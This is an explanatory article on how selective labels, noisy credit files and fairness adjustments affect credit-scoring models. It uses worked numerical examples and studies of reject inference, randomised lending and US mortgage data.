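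P(Y = 1 | X) = P(D = 1 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) + P(D = 0 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0)

The last factor, the default rate of rejected applicants, is unknown because of the selective labels problem. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, state two conditions under which it can still be estimated from the lender's records. Among applicants with the same features, approval must be unrelated to whether they would default, and every applicant, whatever their features, must have had some chance of approval. A lender that always followed a scorecard meets the first condition because the score uses only the features, but fails the second because applicants below the cut-off had no chance of approval. Loan officers who rely on impressions from an interview are likely to violate the first condition.

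### A stricter hidden standard

Suppose 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B have filled in identical forms. Loan officers interview all of them and learn something about their reliability that the forms leave out. The officers approve group A applicants whose interviews were strong or middling, but approve group B applicants only if their interviews were strong.

| Interview | Would default | Applicants in each group | As approved | Bs approved |
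|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Middling | 20% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Weak | 50% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 20% | 100 | 80 | 40 |

The true risk for someone with this form is 20% in both groups. Of the 80 approved As, 10 default, and of the 40 approved Bs, 2 do. A model that can tell the groups apart will estimate a risk of 12.5% for As and 5% for Bs. Both estimates are too low, but the estimate for Bs is further off, which favours them. If the lender accepts risks of up to 10%, it will approve every B and deny every A.

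Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. They prove that when decision-makers know things that are missing from the data, a stricter standard for one group makes a model trained on the selected outcomes more favourable to that group. They found the same pattern in a simulation based on police searches in New York. As with their result on models that copy decisions, if the model cannot fully identify who belongs to the group, the stricter standard can make it either more or less favourable to that group. In the example, a model with no information about group would give everyone a risk of 10%.

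Four times as many Bs will default as the model predicts, so this is not a reason to favor biased officers. The lender will at least discover the error, because it will make the loans and see the defaults. If a model overestimates people's risk, the lender turns them away and never learns that the estimate was wrong.

Hidden factors can also make a group look riskier than it is. If the safest Bs tend to get cheaper offers elsewhere, those who accept this lender's loans will be riskier than Bs in general. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) estimates how much such factors could matter at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. It covers 372,346 applications for personal loans. Only about a third led to a loan, so the rest have no recorded outcome.

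The researchers assumed that unfunded applicants could be up to twice as likely to default as funded applicants with the same features. If 3% of funded applicants with some set of features default, the worst-case rate for all applicants with those features is 3.3% if the bank funds 90% of them, but 5.7% if it funds 10%. Ranking applicants by the worst case can therefore change their order. If the bank lent to the safest third, using the worst-case score would change the decision for 10.1% of all applicants. The factor of two is an assumption, and no one can tell from the bank's records whether it is too high or too low.

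### How interest rates enter the label

Suppose loan officers used to charge borrowers in group B more than equally risky borrowers in group A. If higher payments cause defaults, group B will have defaulted more often, and a model trained on those records will rate new applicants from group B as riskier even if the lender now charges everyone the same. The effect of higher payments on defaults is hard to estimate from ordinary loan data because lenders generally charge riskier people more. Experiments that set loan terms at random avoid this problem.

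*The Difficulties of Financial Inclusion via Large Banks* (Castellanos et al., 2019) describes one such experiment in Mexico. A bank randomly assigned 162,000 credit-card customers to annual interest rates of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45% and to different minimum payments, for 26 months from March 2007. The customers already had the card, so the new rates could not affect who borrowed. Over the experiment, 19% defaulted. Cutting the rate by 30 percentage points lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, though it had no effect on the newest borrowers. Losing a job had about seven times as large an effect on default as the rate cut.

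Other experiments support this. In *Forbearance vs. Interest Rates*, Aydın (2024) studied randomised debt relief and found that a lower interest rate had the largest effect on missed payments, even though it reduced the payments least. Borrowers also reacted to payments due in the future, so the effect does not depend only on whether they can afford this month's instalment. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research non-profit, summarises a lender's pricing experiment in which higher rates reduced both demand and repayment. Repayment may have fallen partly because different people borrowed.

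Past overcharging can therefore raise a group's recorded default rate, but the effect may be modest for ordinary differences in price. If the Mexican result scaled in proportion, charging one group 5 percentage points more would add about 0.4 points to its default rate. Overcharging makes a group look riskier, whereas the stricter interviews made Bs look safer. A lender that did both to Bs could not tell from its own records whether its model was too harsh or too lenient on them.

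### Filling in the missing outcomes

*Reject inference* means giving rejected applicants estimated outcomes so that a model can learn from them too. The simplest method labels them all as defaults. In the interview example, the data would then contain 30 defaults among the As (10 real and 20 assumed) and 62 among the Bs (2 real and 60 assumed). The model would rate Bs as about twice as risky as As, although the true risk is the same. The 60 assumed defaults are the officers' rejections under a different label. Rambachan and Roth prove that a model trained on such labels learns the decision-makers' bias, just as it would if trained on their decisions.

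Hard cut-off augmentation trains a model on approved borrowers, uses it to score rejected applicants, and labels those above a chosen risk threshold as defaults. Suppose 100 rejected applicants each have an estimated risk of 60% and the threshold is 50%. The method records 100 defaults, although the estimates imply only about 60. Parcelling would label a random 60 as defaults, or somewhat more if the lender believes that rejected applicants are riskier than the model estimates. Both methods take the new labels from the old model and add no new observations of repayment. A lender that does this at every update will increasingly train its models on the estimates of earlier ones.

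Outside evidence is better, such as rejected applicants' payments on their other loans, which *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses for American mortgages.

### A test on borrowers approved at random

Researchers can test whether reject inference works only if they know how rejected applicants would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have rejected. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 borrowers it had approved in the usual way.

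Monedo normally accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the two samples are comparable, between 73% and 84% of the people it rejected would have defaulted. Most of its rejections were therefore correct, but labelling every rejected applicant as a default would be wrong for 16% to 27% of them.

The researchers' own method, *bias-aware self-learning*, labels only some of the 18,047 rejected applicants in the data:

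1. An algorithm measures how closely each rejected applicant resembles the approved borrowers. The method discards the most similar, who would add little information, and the least similar, for whom any guess would be unreliable.
2. A logistic regression trained on approved borrowers scores a random sample of the rest. The method labels only those with the highest and lowest estimated risks, and it adds more defaults than good loans because rejected applicants are riskier overall.
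3. Boosted trees are fitted to the approved borrowers and the newly labelled applicants together. The second and third steps repeat until the model stops improving.

To decide when to stop, the researchers must judge the model without knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. They randomly label each rejected applicant as defaulting or repaying, using an existing score as the chance of default, and measure the model's performance on all applicants, accepted and rejected. They repeat this many times and average the results, a procedure they call *Bayesian evaluation*.

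The table shows how models trained in different ways performed on the randomly approved borrowers. The last column gives the default rate among the applicants each model rated safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Default rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled as defaults | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Ignored | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Hard cut-off augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
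| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Ignored, but approved borrowers reweighted | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The new method did best, but it lowered the default rate by less than 2 points compared with ignoring rejected applicants. Only four of the nine methods tested ranked above ignoring them. The new method's most helpful step was discarding the most and least similar applicants.

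Selective labels harmed testing more than training. When the researchers tested models only on approved borrowers, their estimates of AUC were typically off by 0.12, compared with 0.01 for Bayesian evaluation. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, had earlier compared many versions of one model. The versions' ranking on approved borrowers had almost no correlation (0.01) with their ranking on an unbiased sample, so a lender that picks the version with the best AUC on its own loans might do about as well choosing at random.

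The financial gains are less certain, because Kozodoi and colleagues calculated them for hypothetical loans averaging $375 at 17.33% interest. They report that self-learning adds $2.97 of profit per loan if the lender loses half of what defaulters owe. By their formula, however, that is the gain over reweighting, and the gain over ignoring rejected applicants is about $3.90. They also report that Bayesian evaluation adds $29.27 per loan by helping the lender choose how many applicants to accept. This is hard to reconcile with the maximum gain they give elsewhere, 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan.

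Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so hidden standards like the officers' were probably rare. The researchers also simulated staff overriding the scorecard based on information missing from the data. Self-learning still beat ignoring rejected applicants. But once overrides affected more than about a fifth of applications, an older method by the economist James Heckman did better than self-learning, because it models the approval decision as well as the outcome.

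These results concern accuracy and profit, and a more accurate model is not necessarily fairer. Coston and colleagues compared applicants from poorer and richer areas using partly simulated data from Commonwealth Bank. When they tested models only on funded applicants, the gaps in predicted risk between poorer and richer areas looked smaller than they were among all applicants.

### Why a fairness adjustment can fail

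*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that selective labels can also leave a model unfair after it has been adjusted to be fair. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 creditworthy applicants, one at every score from 1 to 100, where a higher score is safer. The old lender approved applicants from group A who scored above 20 and applicants from group B who scored above 60, so its record includes 80 creditworthy applicants from A and 40 from B.

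A new lender wants equal opportunity, so it looks for cut-offs that approve half of the creditworthy people in each group. In the loan records, which cover only people who were given loans, cut-offs of 60 for As and 80 for Bs achieve this. Among all creditworthy applicants, however, these cut-offs approve 40% of As and only 20% of Bs.

A single cut-off of 60 would have approved 40% of each group. In the recorded data it would have seemed to favour Bs, because it approves all the recorded Bs but only half of the recorded As. The recorded Bs have high scores only because the old lender had already rejected lower-scoring Bs, and the adjustment penalises Bs for those rejections.

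This can happen even if every score is accurate and the old lender used nothing outside the features. Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, the group to which the old lender gave less benefit of the doubt is disadvantaged again after the adjustment. Small details of the old rule can determine which group that is. In real credit-card data, Kallus and Zhou hid the outcomes of the tenth of cardholders with the lowest incomes, and a range of adjusted rules then disadvantaged younger people. When they used income per dependant instead, the rules disadvantaged older people. The adjustment does work if past approval depended on group alone. For example, if the old lender had rejected a random half of all Bs, the remaining Bs would still have been typical of their group.

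Kallus and Zhou correct for this by giving more weight to approved borrowers who resemble rejected applicants. If the old lender approved one in four people with certain features, each approved person counts as four. This works only if no hidden factor affected approval, and it cannot help with Bs who scored 60 or less, since the old lender approved none of them.

### Lending to a few people at random

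A lender can learn how the applicants it would normally reject repay by lending to some of them. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) explains that learning from selective labels requires some randomness in decisions, so that nobody's chance of approval is zero. For example, a lender could approve a random 2% of the applicants below its cut-off and count each of them 50 times in the training data. Because the lender picks these borrowers at random, it can use their repayments to detect both the effects of a hidden standard and mistakes in reject inference.

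Small experiments give imprecise estimates, especially for minority groups. With 1,967 loans, Monedo could estimate its applicants' overall default rate to within about 2 percentage points. A group that made up 7% of applicants would have only about 140 people in the sample, and the margin of error for its default rate would be about 8 points.

The loans are also expensive. Under Kozodoi and colleagues' profit assumptions, a borrower with a 66% chance of default costs the lender about $80 on average, so 1,967 such loans would lose roughly $158,000. If the experiment led the lender to a method that earned an extra $3.90 per loan, the lender would have to make about 40,000 loans to recover the cost. That may be a good investment for a large lender, but a small one might never get its money back.

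Random approval is also risky for borrowers. About 1,300 of Monedo's randomly approved customers fell at least three months behind, which could damage their credit records and leave them with debts they could not pay. Some might have been better off if rejected. About 670 repaid, including some who would normally have been refused a loan. The information from these loans mainly benefits the lender and future applicants, which is a good reason to make the lender bear more of the cost.

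Lenders can limit the harm by keeping the loans small. A digital lender in Nigeria, described in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022), automatically approved 4% of new applicants whatever their credit score, with initial limits of about $3 to $36. A lender could also restrict the experiment to people just below its cut-off, or keep any defaults out of credit bureau files. These protections make the results less informative. People may repay $36 but not $3,000, applicants near the cut-off reveal little about those far below it, and borrowers may be more willing to default if the lender won't report it.

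Where staff still make the decisions, a lender can get some of the same information without making extra loans by comparing strict and lenient examiners, as Dobbie and colleagues did at the British lender. This comparison covers only applicants whom at least one examiner would approve. Neither approach corrects for past overcharging if the lender keeps its old prices. To measure the effect of overcharging, the lender would have to randomise interest rates, as the Mexican bank did, which means charging some customers more than others only to collect data.

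## US mortgage borrowers: accurate default labels and unequal results

A lender could use accurate default labels, choose a sensible target, test its model on randomly approved applicants, and still approve one group much more often than another. It could defend this result by saying that whether a borrower fell 90 days behind is a fact, not a loan officer's opinion. If the model predicts that fact well, and one group gets lower scores because more of its members default, the lender could argue that the scores reflect risk rather than prejudice.

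This is a serious objection. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, accurate labels would have solved the problem, because the same share of each group would have repaid. Two large studies of American mortgages are relevant to the harder case, where recorded default rates differ between groups. One supports the objection by showing that inferring borrowers' race is not the main way machine-learning models widen racial gaps. The other shows that credit scores are less accurate for some groups than for others, even when the default labels are correct.

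### Who gains from machine learning

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) asked in *Predictably Unequal?* what would happen if mortgage lenders replaced logistic regression with machine learning. According to their summary, also titled *Predictably unequal?*, they studied about 10 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. They predicted default with logistic regression and then with newer methods, including boosted trees and a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees fitted to random samples of the data.

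The researchers call a borrower a winner if the random forest predicts a lower risk of default than logistic regression. About 65% of White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers were winners, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. A borrower whose predicted risk falls from 5% to 4.9% counts the same as one whose predicted risk falls from 5% to 2%, so these shares don't show how much money is at stake.

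To estimate the effect on interest rates, Fuster and colleagues built a model of lenders competing for borrowers. In that model, machine learning increased the differences in rates both between racial groups and within them. The groups that already paid less gained the most. But machine learning would also allow some people from disadvantaged groups to get a mortgage for the first time.

The prediction about new borrowers is the less certain of the two, because the data show repayment only for people who received loans, and American lenders were unusually strict in the years after the 2008 financial crisis.

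### Flexibility and triangulation

Machine learning could have produced these unequal gains in two ways. One is *triangulation*, in which a model infers a borrower's group from other features and uses the group to predict risk. The other is greater *flexibility*, which lets the model fit relationships that a simpler formula misses. Flexibility can widen the gap between groups even if group membership has no effect on risk.

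Suppose a lender has 300 past borrowers, half from group A and half from group B. Their risk of default depends only on which of three levels of debt they have, and it rises sharply at the highest. The lender's old model fits a straight line to the three levels.

| Debt | Borrowers from A | Borrowers from B | True risk | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 40 | 4% | 2% |
| Medium | 60 | 40 | 4% | 8% |
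| High | 30 | 70 | 16% | 14% |

A flexible model can learn the true risks. When the lender switches to it, the average estimate for A falls from 6.8% to 6.4%, and the average for B rises from 9.2% to 9.6%. The gap between the groups grows from 2.4 points to 3.2, although the model has no information about group and gives any two people with the same debt the same estimate. B is worse off after the switch because the old model had underestimated its average risk.

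Fuster and colleagues separate the two explanations by comparing models that have race among their inputs with models that don't. If a random forest does better than logistic regression mainly because it can infer race from its other inputs, logistic regression should predict about as well once it has race as an input. Adding race won't help much if the random forest's advantage comes from its flexibility, meaning its ability to fit curves like the one in the table. They found that flexibility accounted for most of the increase in disparity.

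A comparison like this tends to overstate triangulation, because race can stand in for a curve that the simple model cannot fit. If the lender in the example added group membership to its straight-line model, the model would estimate that Bs are about 0.9 points riskier than As with the same debt, when in fact there is no difference. The finding in favour of flexibility is more convincing because the test was biased against it.

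The result differs from Tenev's because the labels here record defaults rather than biased decisions. The random forest changed its estimates mainly by fitting the link between borrowers' finances and default more closely, which supports the objection on this point.

### Scores that are less accurate for some groups

A model can be right about a group's average risk and still be bad at distinguishing higher-risk members from lower-risk ones. In *How Costly is Noise?*, the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson tested whether VantageScore 3.0 was equally accurate for different groups of American mortgage applicants. They had credit records for 50 million people, linked to marketing data with names and addresses, which they used to estimate race and ethnicity. They put all minorities into one group. They also compared applicants in the bottom quarter by estimated income with everyone else.

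To estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, the researchers looked at those applicants' other debts. An applicant counted as a default if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line within two years of applying for the mortgage. This worked for most rejected applicants because 91% of them had some form of credit. Across all types of loan, 36% of rejected applicants with credit fell that far behind, compared with about 10% of approved applicants.

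The study measures how well the score predicts trouble with other debts, which is a useful but rough guide to mortgage default. Among approved applicants, 42% of those who fell 90 days behind on another loan also fell behind on their mortgage, compared with 4% of the rest. But nearly two thirds of those who fell behind on their mortgage had not fallen 90 days behind on any other loan.

| Applicants | AUC of VantageScore 3.0 |
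|---|---|
| Non-minority | 0.863 |
| Minority | 0.805 |
| Higher-income | 0.868 |
| Low-income | 0.787 |

The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants and 9% lower for low-income applicants. The gap is larger when measured by ranking errors. Given one applicant who will default and one who won't, the score ranks the pair wrongly about 14% of the time if both are non-minority applicants and about 20% of the time if both are minority applicants.

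The study's reliance on estimates of race is a weakness, for the reason critics gave the FTC. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues found in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* that errors in such estimates made the measured racial gap in small-business loan approval rates 43% too small. Random misclassification generally makes two groups look more alike, so the true difference in accuracy could be larger than the one in the table.

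But when Blattner and Nelson repeated the test with borrowers' self-reported race, the gap was less than half as large (AUCs of 0.789 and 0.764). They could do this only for approved mortgages, where gaps tend to be smaller, so it is hard to know which figure is closer to the truth. The result for income is more secure, because the gap widened slightly when they used self-reported income (AUCs of 0.842 and 0.746).

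### How noise pulls estimates towards the average

Suppose each applicant has a true level of creditworthiness, measured in points. The average is 650 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ, is 50. The lender cannot see the true level. It sees a reading from the applicant's credit file, which equals the true level plus a random error. The most accurate estimate combines the reading with the average:

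estimate = w × reading + (1 − w) × 650

w = 50² / (50² + e²)

Here e is the standard deviation of the error. Blattner and Nelson assume that lenders use a version of this rule with two sources of information, the credit score and everything else they know about the applicant.

The estimate for someone with a reading of 750 is below 750 because true levels near 700 are much more common than true levels near 800, so most people with that reading have an error in their favor. The larger the errors usually are, the closer the lender's estimate should be to 650.

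Suppose estimated credit scores are typically off by 25 points for a *thick* file, which covers many loans over many years, and by 50 points for a *thin* one. The lender approves anyone whose estimated score is at least 710.

| | Thick file | Thin file |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the reading (w) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Estimate if the reading is 750 | 730 | 700 |
| Estimate if the reading is 550 | 570 | 600 |
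| Chance of approval for someone whose true level is 750 | 84% | 34% |
| Share of all applicants approved | 9% | 4.5% |

The two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but the lender approves twice as many of those with thick files. Excellent borrowers with thin files are hurt most. A thin-file applicant with a true level of 750 needs a reading of at least 770 to get the loan, while a thick-file applicant with the same true level needs only 725.

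The lender's estimates are nevertheless calibrated, so it could truthfully say that it had not underestimated either group's average creditworthiness.

Noise helps weak borrowers, since a reading of 550 leads to an estimate of 600 for a thin file but only 570 for a thick one. It can also raise a whole group's approval rate if the lender is lenient. With a cut-off of 590, the lender would approve 95.5% of applicants with thin files and 91% of those with thick ones. Noise lowers a group's approval rate when the cut-off is above the group's average. This was probably the case for minority mortgage applicants, since lenders approved only 37% of them.

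A credit model can learn this rule from its training data. If past borrowers with few accounts had unpredictable outcomes, the model minimizes log loss by giving similar applicants estimates close to the average. A model that uses the number of accounts as a feature can learn to do this for thin files only.

VantageScore 3.0 does not seem to have made the full adjustment for each group. Blattner and Nelson found that differences in score corresponded to smaller differences in default among minority and low-income applicants than among others, so people with the same score defaulted at different rates depending on their group. Simulations in the paper show that noise can produce such patterns without any bias, though researchers have often taken them as evidence that scores are biased. Whatever the cause, this version of the score falls short of the calibration standard that VantageScore applies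 to its products.

### Poor models, poor data or unpredictable lives

A score can be less accurate for one group because the model fits that group badly, because the data about its members are less informative, or because whether they will default is harder to predict from any data. Blattner and Nelson call these approximation error, data error and irreducible error. A better model built on the same data would remove only the approximation error.

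To test for it, they trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, 23% of them from minorities. Their machine-learning models used 219 features from the credit reports. If minority applicants' finances followed different patterns, a model fitted only to those applicants should predict their defaults better than one fitted to everybody.

| | AUC, non-minority | AUC, minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
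| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| Boosted trees, one model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| Boosted trees, separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| Boosted trees, groups given equal weight | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Using a separate model for each group made almost no difference, and neither did giving the two groups equal weight in training. The same was true with logistic regression, which is much less able to infer an applicant's group from other features. The legal ban on using race in credit scores is therefore unlikely to be why the scores are less accurate for minorities. Boosted trees were more accurate than VantageScore for both groups, but most of the gap between the groups remained.

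The data explained more of the unequal results. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. Defaults were also harder to predict for people who had defaulted before. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) quotes Blattner's explanation that a single default several years ago may not reveal much about the future.

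To measure the combined effect, the researchers sorted applicants' credit files into nine types by whether the file was thin or thick, whether a thick file included a mortgage, and how serious any past default was. Minority applicants more often had the types of file for which the score predicts poorly, and this accounted for 46% of the difference in AUC. For low-income applicants the figure was 53%.

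Past defaults seem to matter more than thin files in the study's breakdown, though accounts of the study give thin files most of the attention. The study counts a file as thin if it has fewer than nine accounts or less than ten years of history, so many of these files were not very thin. Among non-minority applicants who had never defaulted, the AUC was nearly the same for thin files (0.827) and thick files with a mortgage (0.820). Among non-minority applicants with thin files and a past default of 90 days or more, it was 0.688. About 24% of minority applicants had a thin file with a serious default, compared with 11% of others.

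This complicates the idea that the data are at fault, because a record of a past default may be accurate but not help much in separating people who have recovered from those who will default again. A lender would need more information, such as whether the default followed an illness or whether the borrower now has a steady job.

The rest of the difference in accuracy was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Among applicants with clean, thin files, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority applicants. An earlier version of *How Costly is Noise?*, dated May 2021, attributed part of this gap to differences in how defaults are reported. That would have weakened the claim that default labels are facts, because a credit file records only the missed payments that lenders report, and a borrower who defaults with a lender that reports nothing can have a clean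 file.

In the June 2021 version, the researchers added data on payday loans, which the main credit bureaus often miss, but the gap did not shrink. They now suggest that irreducible error may explain it. Earlier research had found that the earnings of minority and low-income workers are more sensitive to recessions, and a person who loses a job after applying for a loan may default no matter how good their file was. The evidence is only suggestive, and the researchers accept that other data, such as bank transaction records, might still help.

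### What better data would change

A difference in AUC doesn't show how many people lose a loan because of it. To estimate that, Blattner and Nelson had to measure the default risk of applicants near the cut-off. They used examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that has regulators check whether banks meet the credit needs of all parts of their communities. Banks approve more loans in poorer areas shortly before an examination, so the additional borrowers are people they would otherwise have narrowly rejected.

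About 6.9% of the minority borrowers in this group and 6.3% of the others defaulted. Under the outcome test that Dobbie and colleagues applied to the British lender, these rates give no sign that banks held minority applicants to a higher standard. But the margins of error are about 5 and 3.5 points, respectively, so the test could have missed a fairly large bias.

The researchers then built a model of competing lenders that was consistent with these default rates, the actual approval rates and the credit scores. In this model, the typical error is 2.2 times as large in minority applicants' scores as in other applicants' scores. The next table shows what the model predicts would happen if the errors were the same size for both groups and everyone's true risk stayed the same.

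| | Approved now | Approved with equally accurate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-minority | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Minority | 37.4% | 45.4% |
| Higher-income | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Low-income | 35.7% | 36.5% |

The racial gap in approvals falls from 17.1 points to 9.1, but the income gap hardly moves. The claim in the paper's abstract that equal accuracy could reduce disparities in approval rates for disadvantaged groups "by approximately half" therefore holds for minority applicants but not for low-income ones. Low-income applicants would still benefit, because lenders would approve fewer people who were too risky. The share of low-income applicants approved by mistake falls from 9.9% to 5.5%.

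Minority applicants gain partly because lenders reject fewer good borrowers by mistake. Such rejections fall from 9.7% of minority applicants to 6.0%. Lenders that make fewer bad loans also earn more at the same cut-off, and the rest of the gain depends on the model's assumption that competition then forces them to lower the cut-off until the extra profit disappears. The paper's figures imply that 33% of minority applicants are safe enough to clear the present cut-off and that 46% would clear the new one. A lender with little competition might keep the profit and leave its cut-off unchanged.

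In the model, mistaken rejections among low-income applicants would double, from 6.2% to 12.6%, if lenders relied only on credit scores. Lenders now use other information too, which may include a borrower's savings or the size of the deposit. Automating a decision could therefore make it less accurate for low-income applicants if the lender discarded that information.

Noisy files can also stay noisy. A person refused a mortgage cannot build a record of paying one, so their file is less informative the next time they apply. Blattner and Nelson call this *credit score hysteresis*, borrowing economists' term for unemployment that persists because people have been out of work.

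### A more accurate model with a wider gap

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026), a more accurate model hurt disadvantaged borrowers, even if better information helps them. The study used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a 12-month default rate of 15.2%. It compared the approval rate of a marginalised group, defined by both ethnicity and social position, with that of other applicants, using a ratio where 1 means equal rates.

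| Model | AUC | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

If the lender approved 60% of other applicants, it would approve about 40%, 35% and 50% of the marginalised group at these ratios. Logistic regression also approved creditworthy members of the group 16.5 percentage points less often than other creditworthy applicants, although it used no sensitive attributes.

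The neural network's result is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's, which assumes better information about the disadvantaged group only and no change in its average risk. A new model re-estimates everybody's risk. It may correct an underestimate of a group's average risk, as in the debt example, or its predictions may improve more for one group than for another. The published figures don't show which of these happened at the Southern European lender.

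The *Brier score* also gives a reason to doubt that the models measured risk well. It is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Giving every applicant a 15.2% chance of default would produce a score of 0.152 × 0.848 = 0.129. The logistic regression did worse, scoring 0.162. Unless the applicants used for testing defaulted much more often than the rest, its probabilities must have been badly off, even though its ranking of applicants was informative. A lender could not defend such a model by claiming that its estimates simply reflect risk.

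Alcarva tried several corrections. *Adversarial debiasing* trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model when the second is accurate. The corrected model was more accurate than logistic regression and came much closer to equal approval rates, but its AUC was 2.7 points below the uncorrected neural network's. *Reweighing* changes how much each past case counts in training. It raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. Alcarva concludes that the conflict between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people usually assume.

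That conclusion is reasonable for this lender, but the corrections need a different justification when the labels are accurate. Reweighing gives each combination of group and outcome the weight

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

Suppose the marginalised group makes up 20% of applicants and 25% of its members default, compared with 12.75% of other applicants. The weighting counts each default in the group as 0.61 of a case and each default outside it as 1.19, so both groups have a default rate of 15.2% in the weighted data. This could make the data more accurate if prejudiced labels caused the group's higher rate, but if the labels are right, the lender has deliberately removed a real difference in risk from its training data. A small loss of AUC does not justify removing it, though the lender may have other good reasons to do so.

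### Which differences are unfair

*How Costly is Noise?* estimates that less accurate scores account for 8 points of the 17-point gap in approvals for minority mortgage applicants. The other 9 points remain when the scores are equally accurate and, under the model's assumptions, reflect real differences in default risk. For low-income applicants, almost the whole gap remains. The objection is therefore right about much of the disparity, though the exact split depends on rough estimates of race and on how a hypothetical competitive market would behave.

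It is wrong about the part that comes from noise, because the default labels can all be correct while the features measure some people's creditworthiness badly. A good borrower who is turned down because of a thin credit file has a complaint that any lender should accept, since the lender would have made money on the loan. Seeing this as a mistake doesn't require a theory of justice, although people can still disagree about who should pay for better data.

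Suppose two applicants each have a 15% chance of default. One is an immigrant whose employer lays off immigrants first, and the other has chosen a job with an unpredictable income. The lender's expected loss is the same for both, and both estimates are correct. Many people would think that only the first applicant has been treated unjustly, but by the employer rather than the lender. Showing that the lender should make up for it requires a further argument.

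The French banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR (2026), draws a related distinction between disparity, bias and discrimination in a discussion paper on fairness. It argues that a disparity is not necessarily discrimination, because calling it that involves a moral judgment that depends on the context. It also points out that financial rules often protect customers by barring firms from lending or selling to them, while the European Union's AI Act focuses more on people being excluded. Refusing someone a risky loan could therefore count as protection under financial rules and as a harm under the AI Act.

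One argument that such refusals are unfair is that most of the people refused would have repaid. Of 100 applicants with a 15% risk of default, 85 would repay, but the lender refuses them because it cannot tell them from the other 15. Another argument is that refusals can add to earlier injustice. If discrimination at work has made a group's incomes less secure, refusing its members mortgages also denies them a common way of building wealth, which would have made them safer borrowers in future.

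But lending to them costs money. Suppose a lender that normally accepts default risks of up to 8% makes 100 mortgages of $200,000 to people with a 15% risk. If it loses 40% of the loan in each default, the figure Blattner and Nelson use, the seven additional defaults cost $560,000, or $5,600 per loan. The lender's owners, its other customers or taxpayers would have to pay. The borrowers who default may also lose their homes and be worse off than if the lender had refused them.

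The second argument seems stronger for mortgages, because owning a home can change a family's finances for decades. It is much weaker for an expensive short-term loan. Even where the argument holds, a lender does not have to pretend that a 15% risk is 8%. A government could guarantee part of the loan, or the lender could accept a higher risk for some applicants and record the cost openly. Either would keep the risk estimate accurate and show who was paying for the decision.

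## Tests of ways to correct biased labels

Reweighting the training data to equalise default rates hides a real difference in risk when the default labels are accurate. When the labels are wrong, a correction is meant to recover the scores that a model would have learned from correct labels. Nobody can check whether it has succeeded without knowing the correct labels, so researchers often take labels they are willing to treat as correct, add errors, and compare the corrected model's predictions with the originals, as Tenev did with mortgage decisions.

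### Flipping labels in controlled amounts

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, ran this kind of experiment on seven datasets that fairness researchers often use. They changed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's good labels to bad in the training data and left the test labels unchanged. They also trained a separate model to predict each person's group from the other features, and used its AUC to measure how strong the proxy variables were.

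German Credit is the only one of the datasets that concerns lending. It classes 1,000 borrowers as good or bad risks, and the disadvantaged group is people aged 25 or under. The table gives the equal opportunity gap, which is how many percentage points less often the model correctly classifies truly good cases in the disadvantaged group than in the other group. The results are for neural networks on image data and logistic regression on all other data.

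| What the model predicts | Groups compared by | AUC for guessing the group | Gap, no flips | Gap, 20% flipped | Gap, all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease on a chest X-ray | Gender | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Income above $50,000 | Marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Low violent crime in a community | Race | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Income above $50,000 | Gender | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
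| Skin condition in a photograph | Skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
| Good credit risk | Age | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| No reoffending | Race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment | Race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

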